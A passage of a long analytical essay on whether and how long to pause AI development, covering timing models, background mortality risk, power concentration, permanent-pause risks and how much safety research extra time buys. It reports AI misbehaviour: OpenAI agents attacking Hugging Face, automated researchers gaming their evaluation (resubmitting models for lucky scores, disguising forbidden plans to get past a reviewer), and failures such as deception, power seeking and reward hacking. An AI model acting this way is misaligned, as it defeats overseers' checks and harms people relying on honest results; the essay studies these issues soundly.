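MIRI's supporters can fairly reply that the rule compares building now with waiting slightly longer, so it can miss a large improvement that comes late, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares hope for from enhanced people. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence stayed at 95% for 35 years, the shortest time given earlier for genetic selection, and then dropped to 5%. Even with Bostrom's background risk, about 42% of people alive today would live to see the launch, and they would have a 95% chance of surviving it. Someone alive today would therefore have about a 40% chance of benefiting, compared with 5% if superintelligence were built now. A very long halt can be best for people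 already alive, but only if enhancement works that well and the halt holds.

### How large the background risk is

Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by dividing one by the 40 years the average person has left. Carlsmith gets 0.75% by dividing about 60 million deaths a year by a population of about 8 billion. Carlsmith has not fully worked out why the two figures differ, but he thinks Bostrom's is significantly too high.

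Bostrom's own daily death toll supports Carlsmith. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. A background risk of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year. The figures differ because Bostrom assumes the same risk of death in every remaining year of life, whereas most people now alive are young enough that their risk is low and will rise later.

Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, so 0.75% becomes too low. For this reason, the ten-year delay in the table is probably somewhat too long.

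Some of Bostrom's refinements also lengthen the delay. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the four-month delay in the first example grows to almost two and a half years. Risk aversion has a similar effect. But people have more reason to hurry if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

The background risk could also change while people wait. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, because many more people would still be alive. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, though he thinks it more plausible if AGI is decades away. But if AI made biological weapons easier to produce, waiting would become more dangerous.

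You might reduce your own background risk through cryonics, freezing your body after death in the hope that someone can later revive it. Carlsmith replies that even a 50% chance of revival would only halve that risk, and he thinks the real chance is much lower.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

The best time to build differs from person to person. A 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. When *R* is 20%, waiting another year improves that person's chances if it lowers *R* by more than 0.06 percentage points. For a very ill person with a 20% chance of dying within the year, waiting would have to lower *R* by 16 points.

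Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner. Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, and he thinks this strengthens the case for speed. He considers the objection that people have had a full life by about 70, so extra years matter less to them. He replies that old age now seems less worth extending largely because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

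The mathematician Olle Häggström, whose reply appeared in February 2026's debate about the paper, thought this was a poor account of what people want.

 

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström imagined asking an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He predicted that they would not even say 1%, and would think the question was crazy. Carlsmith argues that if Bostrom's model described people's real interests, they should already be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they aren't.

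Häggström also objected that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That is reasonable for a decision that could kill everyone, but people who would die during a long halt could also claim a say. Consent is therefore a stronger argument against letting a few companies decide than for any particular length of delay.

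### When future generations count

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, he explained that he had planned to analyse the timing that would best protect humanity's long-term survival, but had set this aside because the paper was already long. In the comments, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible moral view. Häggström was unimpressed by this defence because Bostrom had chosen which half of the analysis to publish first.

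Extinction would prevent future generations from existing, while an individual's death from old age would not. For their sake, the relevant background risk is therefore the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts this at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. At that rate, the first example in the table justifies a delay of about 30 years instead of none, and people should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1%.

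Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had used the same kind of reasoning and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, as Bostrom's model shows.

Counting future generations doesn't justify waiting forever. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years. But if other causes carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, a delay that reduced the risk from AI from 20% to 19% would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about twelve years, because by then the added danger from those causes would have cancelled the gain.

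Carlsmith concludes that an idealised pause would be worthwhile for at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit longer. For each year to be worthwhile, it would have to lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks would be easy for the first few years. He criticises advocates who would continue a pause even if the remaining risk were 1% or less, without asking how quickly it was still falling.

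Some opponents of delay reject the appeal to future generations altogether. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, pointed out that Bostrom's 2003 argument needs several assumptions: that twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good, that replacing everyone now alive with other people would be no loss, that a long delay would not make the eventual civilisation worse, and that welfare in the distant future matters as much as welfare today. He found none of them overwhelmingly compelling. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* adds that even someone who wants to maximise total welfare need not accept the argument, and might ask, for example, whether the members of an AI civilisation could have lives as good as ours. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to giving extinction so much moral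 weight that ordinary ways of judging policy no longer apply.

These are good reasons not to let hypothetical future people outweigh everyone alive today, but they don't justify ignoring the future. A person who gives it even moderate weight will accept a longer delay than Bostrom's model suggests.

The timing argument counts against long delays, whatever method produces them. It counts most heavily against MIRI's halt, which might last for decades. Plan A's delay of about ten years is near the longest worth accepting on Carlsmith's figure for individual deaths, and well within the limit on his figure for existential risk. The argument hardly affects short delays. Even if Anthropic's six-week delay pushed back superintelligence by the full six weeks, it would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk by 0.07 percentage points on Carlsmith's figure, or 0.23 on Bostrom's.

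### Going fast, then stopping briefly

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause before they deploy it fully. Like Larsen and colleagues, he expects safety research to achieve most near the end, and he divides the pause into four stages:

1. For weeks or months, researchers make very rapid progress.
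2. For about another year, progress is still fast, though the easiest problems are gone.
3. For several years, it slows to about the rate before the system existed.
4. After that, it becomes very slow and depends on fundamental research.

Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. Speeding up before the pause can even make sense. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but for some levels of risk the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

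He also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it each time they have cut its risk by another 20%, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are too crude to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but using them to decide when to launch still gives a better expected outcome than fixing the date in advance.

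This is close to the surgical pause Alexander described. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cautions that although stronger models may make safety research more productive, anyone who waits for them faces the earlier dangers without the knowledge an early pause would have provided.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. This pause needs no new enforcement authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that the leading developer may not be far ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, but might push AI work into the military if it exempted national security. An international ban could avoid that exemption, but might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement.

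Bostrom lists many other ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. If people pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe that doesn't happen, people may stop listening to them. Rules could add paperwork without reducing the danger. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, AI capabilities might jump suddenly afterwards. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. He regards them as reasons to design a pause carefully, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

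### Concentrating power

Carlsmith supports restraint, but he worries most that it could give someone too much power. A country that wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI might need overwhelming military strength, perhaps obtained from AI itself. Alternatively, countries might merge their research into a single international project. Whoever controlled that project would control the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor to check them.

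Enforcing a delay creates another danger. Carlsmith thinks it would take a frightening amount of surveillance to be highly confident that nobody was secretly working on better algorithms. A government could later use that surveillance against its opponents.

One reply is that AI could concentrate power even if nobody restrained its development. A company or government that won an unrestricted race might gain an enormous military advantage, and a slower pace would give other institutions more time to prepare. Even a country that doubted the danger of misalignment might join an agreement to prevent a rival from gaining that advantage. Carlsmith also suggests safeguards against abuse by the enforcers, such as splitting oversight between independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates for their powers.

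Those safeguards might help, but they can conflict with the purpose of a pause. If an enforcement agency's powers expire after five years, a halt meant to last for decades depends on a political decision to renew them every five years. An agency without an expiry date is more reliable but also more dangerous if someone abuses its powers.

The objection barely applies when a company delays its own training run or drops out of the race. It is also weak against domestic regulation, because the regulator doesn't build AI. When a company uses its lead to slow down, the danger comes mainly from how it got so far ahead. The objection is strongest against international schemes that one country imposes on the rest or that put all advanced research in one project. Plan A keeps multiple companies competing and gives both the United States and China inspectors. This reduces the danger of a single ruler,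 but it still gives two governments great power over everyone else.

### Ceding ground to authoritarian states

Restraint could also help authoritarian governments gain power. If democracies regulate their companies and authoritarian countries don't, the democracies may lose their lead. An international agreement could have the same effect by giving a country that is behind time to catch up, or by making the leading country share its methods. In the worst case, an authoritarian state might use AI to achieve permanent military and economic dominance.

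Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Some believe that extinction would be so much worse than permanent authoritarian rule that only extinction matters. Others think nobody will be able to control superintelligence, so it makes no difference who builds it first. He doubts that either belief is certain enough to justify ignoring the problem.

Support for a slowdown can depend on how bad someone thinks permanent authoritarian rule would be compared with extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if humanity survives, from 10% to 20%. The slowdown would be worthwhile only if such rule would destroy less than about 56% of the value of humanity's future. Someone who thinks it is nearly as bad as extinction should oppose this slowdown, even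 if they take the danger from AI seriously.

The extra 10 percentage points may be too pessimistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It recommends that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose. If this is right, American restraint is less risky than its opponents fear, and American haste may push China into racing. But China's government could change its mind as it came closer to the lead.

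How much of its relative position a country loses depends on the form of restraint. A leading country that pauses for only part of its lead is still ahead when it resumes, provided it judged the lead correctly. An agreement that stopped progress in every country would in principle leave their ranking unchanged. The United States would lose more of its lead under Plan A, which involves sharing algorithms and letting Chinese companies catch up.

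The longer a country slows only its own AI companies, the more of their lead they can lose to foreign rivals. In the earlier example of a 90-day waiting period, a company whose staff and older models kept working lost about 45 days per cycle. If a Chinese rival six months behind kept its old pace, the American company would lose its lead after four cycles, or about 22 months. Amodei hopes that export controls on chips will slow the rival enough to prevent this, so his case for an extra year or two is much stronger if those controls work.

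### A pause that never ends

Barnett wrote his post for the debate that Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good, but thought it might not stay brief. He estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

This could happen in three ways. Governments might intend a long ban from the beginning, as many have with human cloning. They might extend a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators might allow AI in theory but make approval almost impossible. Barnett compares this with American nuclear power, whose capacity had hardly grown since 1990.

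Other moratoriums did end. Scientists stopped some research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it, and the United States lifted its 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The precedents show that a pause can become permanent, but not how often that happens.

Barnett has a specific reason to expect AI to follow the German example. Many people fear that an AI system could hide its intentions even from experts who examined it closely. If developers had to prove that a system wasn't doing this, he doubts they could manage it in decades, or perhaps even centuries, so the proof would still be missing each time the pause was due to end.

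Bostrom adds a psychological reason why a delay could become indefinite. Governments could agree in principle to launch superintelligence but find a reason to wait whenever the day came, like a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and by the time they grew old, other healthy people could have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless postponement, but that a single dominant power or an international body might allow it.

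Enforcing such a pause could do more harm than the delay itself. As computing gets cheaper, more people can train dangerous systems, so enforcers have to watch more people. Barnett estimated that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, an amount of computing that cost around $1 million in 2023. He argued that governments can't even agree to get rid of tax havens, and that a country could gain far more by breaking an AI ban than a tax haven does. He thought that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

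One commenter replied that this made a permanent pause less likely, because countries would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies. The commenter's point still seems strong for a pause among rival states, any of which could leave. It is weaker if one government already has enough power to enforce the pause everywhere, which is the situation Carlsmith fears.

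Another commenter thought it foolhardy to forgo a stop button just because people might not need it. A government can create the legal power to stop training without using it immediately. That answers the objection to preparing for a pause, but someone would still have to decide when to end the pause.

Barnett also doubted that the danger justified such measures. In 2023, he thought the arguments for catastrophe had little support from the behaviour of real AI systems, and he pointed to GPT-4's good grasp of human morality. That part of his case is weaker now, because OpenAI agents far more capable than GPT-4 attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Their behaviour doesn't prove that a more capable system would kill everyone, but it provides some of the evidence that Barnett said was missing.

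Suppose a pause would halve the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. A rough calculation then shows that the pause would be worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 11%. Barnett's estimate of 10–50% is for a delay of more than ten years, which is much less serious than a permanent ban, and he did not consider a truly permanent one particularly plausible. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that anyone could enforce that choice.

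The danger is smallest when a company uses its lead to pause, since the pause ends when a rival catches up. A fixed waiting period is also fairly safe if the regulator can extend it only once or twice. The danger is greater for restrictions that last until developers meet a standard, including Plan A's final stage and the capability thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI propose. It is greatest for MIRI's halt, because that has no expiry date.

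Carlsmith's flexible safety standard would help avoid an endless pause, but it could be very hard to defend in public. In the table's example with a background risk of 0.75%, the best time to build comes when the risk of catastrophe is still 7%. A government following the standard would have to tell its citizens that it was approving a system with a one in fourteen chance of killing them.

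## Whether more time produces more safety

Bostrom and Carlsmith both had to assume how much a year of safety work would lower the risk. That depends on how much useful research people do in the time they gain, which is the product of the three factors in Emrik's 2022 calculation:

safety output = labour × productivity × duration

Labour can include work done by AI systems as well as people. If 600 researchers have five years left, a one-year delay adds 600 person-years of work, or 20%. If they had only one year left, the same delay would double the total.

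Delay gives the field more time for safety research, but it can reduce how much gets done in that time. If rules extended a five-year period to six years but made everyone a sixth less productive throughout, the field would get no more done than it would have in the original five years.

### What researchers need besides time

The estimate of 300 technical safety researchers used in the 2022 arguments is out of date. Stephen McAleese, whose 2022 estimate was also about 300, estimated in 2025 that there were about 600, and about 500 more people in policy and other non-technical work. The technical field therefore appears to have doubled in about three years, though his count depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher and is more than a year old.

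Some safety organisations can now raise a lot of money, but the AI companies have far more. METR received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. WPXI, an American television station, reported that Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81 billion, over a thousand times as much.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so limits on chips can slow safety research too.

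Access to the newest models is harder to gain through extra time. When METR examined Anthropic's research this autumn, the company had three unreleased models that it had trained between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outside researchers who study only public models are therefore months behind. A pause would let them catch up only if companies gave them access to unreleased models.

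Finally, the field needs a research plan and a way to tell real progress from apparent progress. Without them, more people and more years can produce many papers that don't make AI safer.

### Sequential and parallel research

The formula treats ten people working for one year as equivalent to one person working for ten. Soares argued in 2022, in *A note about differential technological development*, that much of alignment research doesn't work this way. Many people can do some of it at once, but other parts take a long time however many people join, because each step depends on the one before.

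He gave a simplified example. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, for instance with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is a disaster, even if the project also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

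Soares thinks studying how current models behave is mostly parallel work, since thousands of people can make observations at the same time. He thinks finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential, and compares it to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers who learn a flawed theory when they are young enough to replace it.

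A smaller example shows when a year of delay is better than doubling the field. Suppose that 600 researchers have five years, and that they can work on the sequential and parallel parts at the same time. If the longest sequential problem takes *s* years and the parallel work takes *P* person-years, then *N* researchers need

the larger of *s* and *P* / *N*

years to finish. In none of the four cases below would they finish without help.

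| Longest sequential problem | Parallel work | With one more year | With twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2,400 person-years | Finished | Not finished |
| 3 years | 4,800 person-years | Not finished | Finished |
| 4 years | 3,300 person-years | Finished | Finished |
| 6 years | 4,800 person-years | Not finished | Not finished |

In the first case, the extra people have nothing useful to do, because everyone is waiting for a solution to the sequential problem. In the second, an extra year adds only 600 of the 1,800 person-years the field still lacks. In the last, the researchers would need both the extra year and the extra people.

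Nobody knows which case is closest to reality. Soares invented his four 25-year problems for illustration, and no one has a list of the real ones. A commenter on his post objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, and that engineering is easier to divide up, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Another commenter replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody does.

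A third commenter questioned whether anyone needs a complete theory. Developers might only need a "craft" of alignment that works on the next generation of systems, and could then use those systems to improve it for the generation after. Carlsmith's plan for automated alignment research relies on something similar. If this approach works, most of the research can be done in parallel, and the case for decades of delay is much weaker. But the craft has to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, and developers may have to slow down to ensure that it does.

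Doubling the field may also achieve less than the table suggests. Soares has observed that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. More lines of research make it more likely that one of them is right, but if each takes decades to produce results, even the right one will still take that long.

### Whether a pause starves alignment research

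Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, which publishes open AI models, argued against a pause in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. In her view, alignment researchers make progress by trying a method on the strongest models, seeing where it fails, and improving it. If frontier development stopped, they would lose that feedback and have to rely on theories about systems nobody had built. She thought such theorising had achieved little before large language models existed.

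In terms of the formula, Belrose thinks a pause lowers productivity by more than it raises duration. A comment on Soares's post gives a supporting example. Researchers can make little sense of the patterns learned by a small image-recognition network trained on handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of the patterns learned by a much larger network trained on photographs. The more capable system was easier to understand, and years spent studying the small one would not have revealed that.

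Amodei agrees with Belrose that a slowdown in 2023 would have been wasted, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is true, researchers could keep learning from them for years during a pause that began now.

Researchers still have plenty to study without a new frontier model, because familiar problems remain unsolved even in small models. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers were documenting in 2023. In a 2026 study of a small model, methods developed to reduce sycophancy closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect score in the runs with reported figures.

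Belrose's argument is stronger against a very long pause. Some failures may not appear until models are more capable, so researchers could become very good at fixing the problems of 2026 and learn nothing about those of the next generation. The argument would apply most to MIRI's proposed halt and least to pacing, under which new models would still arrive and researchers would have longer to study each one.

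Soares gave a different answer to people who wanted to get close to AGI before doing most of the safety work. He accepted that they might then have far more researchers and better systems to study, but he expected them to have only a few years left. That would be enough for research that can be done in parallel, but far too little for a problem that takes 25 years. Both his objection and Belrose's therefore depend partly on which kind of research matters. A short delay close to AGI makes sense if progress will come from experiments, but if it will come from new concepts, the better goal is to gain as many years as possible, starting now.

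### What automated researchers have achieved

If AI systems can do alignment research, they could increase the labour available for it far faster than hiring could. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems can do this research, using ten known problems. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Kirchner works for the company. The automated researchers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and they had to fix each problem in a small open model provided for it.

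| Failure | What the small model did wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gave up a true answer because the user believed something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeyed a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Followed instructions hidden in the data it was reading |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it didn't need |
| Deception | Stated something it knew to be false when under pressure |
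| Hallucination | Made claims that the source in front of it did not support |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group affect what it wrote |
| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know |

For each failure, the process went as follows:

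1. Four AI agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five automated researchers each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The automated researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
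5. All five saw the score on a shared forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero overall. They also excluded methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

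For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they reduced it in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues then compared the machines with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

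The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, so they couldn't improve it. The machines' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and some of those would score well partly by luck. A fairer test would let the people see their scores and try again several times.

Five automated researchers at $4 an hour each would still cost only about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the chips used for training, while one person working eight hours cost $1,200. The automated researchers did about as well in 30 runs that started from a person's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own.

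In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In its best attempt, training on only about 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the audit covered only the ten failures Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the released version had been trained for much more than that.

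These results are good evidence that AI systems can already do a lot of parallel research cheaply, at least when they can test whether they have succeeded. They provide much less evidence about sequential research. The automated researchers mostly refined what they found in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known approach. When Chen and colleagues forced them to be more original, the results in the longer conversations got much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

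Research also slows when failures are harder to observe. A 30-minute training run lets an automated researcher try hundreds of ideas. If a model misbehaves only after working on its own for several days, testing a single idea may take many long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will then advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

More copies will not always help with this. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. The forum in Chen's experiment was one such means. When the five automated researchers working on sycophancy could no longer read each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%, though this was a single run.

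Chen and colleagues also found 39 cases of cheating by the automated researchers among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the automated researcher resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. That is reassuring, but the same model that did the research also did the final check for cheating, and Chen and colleagues say it was not trying hard to hide its cheating. A more capable and less honest system could hide its cheating better, and people would have the most trouble catching it in areas where they have no reliable test.

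### When capabilities improve twice as fast

Even if a pause works as intended, its length in months is a poor measure of how much time researchers have gained. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing employees and examining internal data.

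The main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

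The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the result fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, a limitation that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also notes in its own finding of faster progress. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

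Suppose dangerous systems were two years away at the old pace. If progress has doubled in speed, they are now one year away. Anthropic's six-week delay, even if every other company matched it, would recover less than an eighth of the lost year. To recover all of it, companies would have to delay by a full year or go back to the old pace.

A safety team's ability to keep up depends on how much time it has per unit of capability, which can shrink even while the company is observing a delay. If the team's checks take four months and a new model arrives every four months, it can just keep up. If new models start arriving every two months, it can properly check only half of them.

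The team might keep up if AI helped it as much as it helps the people building the models, so that its four months of checks took two. Chen's results suggest this is possible for some alignment work. It is less likely for anything that depends on human judgement or agreement, such as deciding whether to trust a safety case, negotiating with another government or passing a law. These take about as long as before, so they will need a larger share of any delay if capabilities keep accelerating.

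Acceleration also means that each week of delay sets the company back further. Six weeks at the new pace produce about as much progress as twelve at the old one. WPXI reported that Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

### How people waste the time they gain

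A pause can easily begin before anyone has agreed what to do with it. Supporters of delay still disagree about whether to use the time for new theory, better tests, automated research or making people smarter. They don't need to agree completely, since different groups can try different things. But somebody has to decide in advance which results would justify resuming, or the pause will end when people lose patience. Anthropic's January review will be useful only if the company knows what progress it would consider sufficient.

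Safety research can reduce the time available for safety work if it also advances capabilities. Soares often heard researchers defend such work by saying that it advanced alignment more. By the output formula, a month of work by a field of 600 researchers equals 50 person-years. A project that brings dangerous AI one month closer therefore has to contribute more than 50 person-years of alignment research to be a net gain. If the field's progress depends on steps that must be done in order, no amount of parallel work can make up for the lost month.

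Avoiding such projects would rule out a lot of useful research. For example, methods for supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, if they work, tend to make those systems more useful. A commenter on Soares's post thought that some capabilities research might help by giving people longer between understanding roughly how AGI will work and facing a superintelligence. Another expected that people would build superintelligence before they understood it, so there would be no such period to extend. Automated research makes the problem worse, because an AI system that can raise safety scores can probably raise capability scores too, and a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to use it for both.

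People can also spend a pause improving test scores that have little to do with the danger. When the automated researchers in Chen's study had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests. To make gains that carried over, they needed several tests built in different ways, and even those covered only failures that someone had already noticed. A company that wants to resume training also has a strong reason to choose tests it can pass.

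Anthropic's productivity figures show how far a convenient measure can be from the real quantity. In October, employees using its most capable internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. The company had earlier reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all share his view, pointed out that this did not mean they were doing eight times as much research, though he still concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. METR estimated the improvement of the models at about a factor of two. These figures measure different things over different periods, but a safety team that judged itself by the employees' guess would think it had done six times as much as it would if it used METR's estimate. During a pause,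 a company that made this mistake could resume too early.

Staffing is also a problem. If a tenth of the leading companies' roughly 5,000 technical staff moved to safety research during a pause, they would nearly double the field. But in six weeks those 500 people would do only 58 person-years of work, and most would spend the first weeks learning the subject. Many would return to their old projects as soon as training resumed, perhaps before finishing anything. Others might keep improving training methods in small experiments that the pause did not cover.

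A longer pause gives people who are new to safety work time to become useful, but it also makes their old jobs harder to keep open. Companies could make better use of these people by starting to teach them before the pause begins and by assigning them to safety work for a fixed period that continues after model training restarts. A surprise delay of a few weeks mostly helps researchers who already have a half-finished project and know what they would do next.

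## How long a slowdown can last

Moving people to safety work helps only if a slowdown lasts long enough for them to learn the subject and finish a project. A company that slows down alone has only the time it takes its nearest rival to catch up. Governments that slow down together could have longer, but a hidden project might catch up with them, or one of them might leave the agreement.

### What one company can do with its lead

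If a company stops completely, its lead lasts as many months as it was ahead. If it only slows down, the lead lasts longer. Suppose the company is *L* months ahead and works at a fraction *s* of its rival's speed. It loses 1 − *s* months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts

*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. A company with a seven-month lead could stop for 7 months, work at half speed for 14, or work at three-quarters speed for 28. In all three cases, its later models arrive seven months late. Pacing spreads the same delay over a longer period, which helps if safety researchers want to study new models as they appear.

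But the rival may not keep a steady pace. If it learns from the leader's published methods and model outputs, it will slow down when the leader stops producing new ones. It will speed up if AI systems do a growing share of its research. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

The leading American companies are usually too close together for any of them to gain much time by slowing down alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. At 14 points a year, Google was less than two months ahead of OpenAI and about three and a half months ahead of Anthropic. The margins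 of error overlap, so the order is uncertain.

Those models are a year old, but when Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, he still described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic had three this autumn, so its lead may be longer than outsiders can tell, unless rivals are holding back models too. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Even if that is true, a lead of two or three months allows only a short pause.

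### How far behind China is

If all American companies slowed down together, the slowdown could last until Chinese developers caught up. Several organisations have estimated how long that would take. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese scores on its index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes them. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a British government study of that model and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives an estimate based on dozens of tests, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser.

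| Who made the estimate | Period or models | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| David Sacks | June 2026 | 6–9 months |
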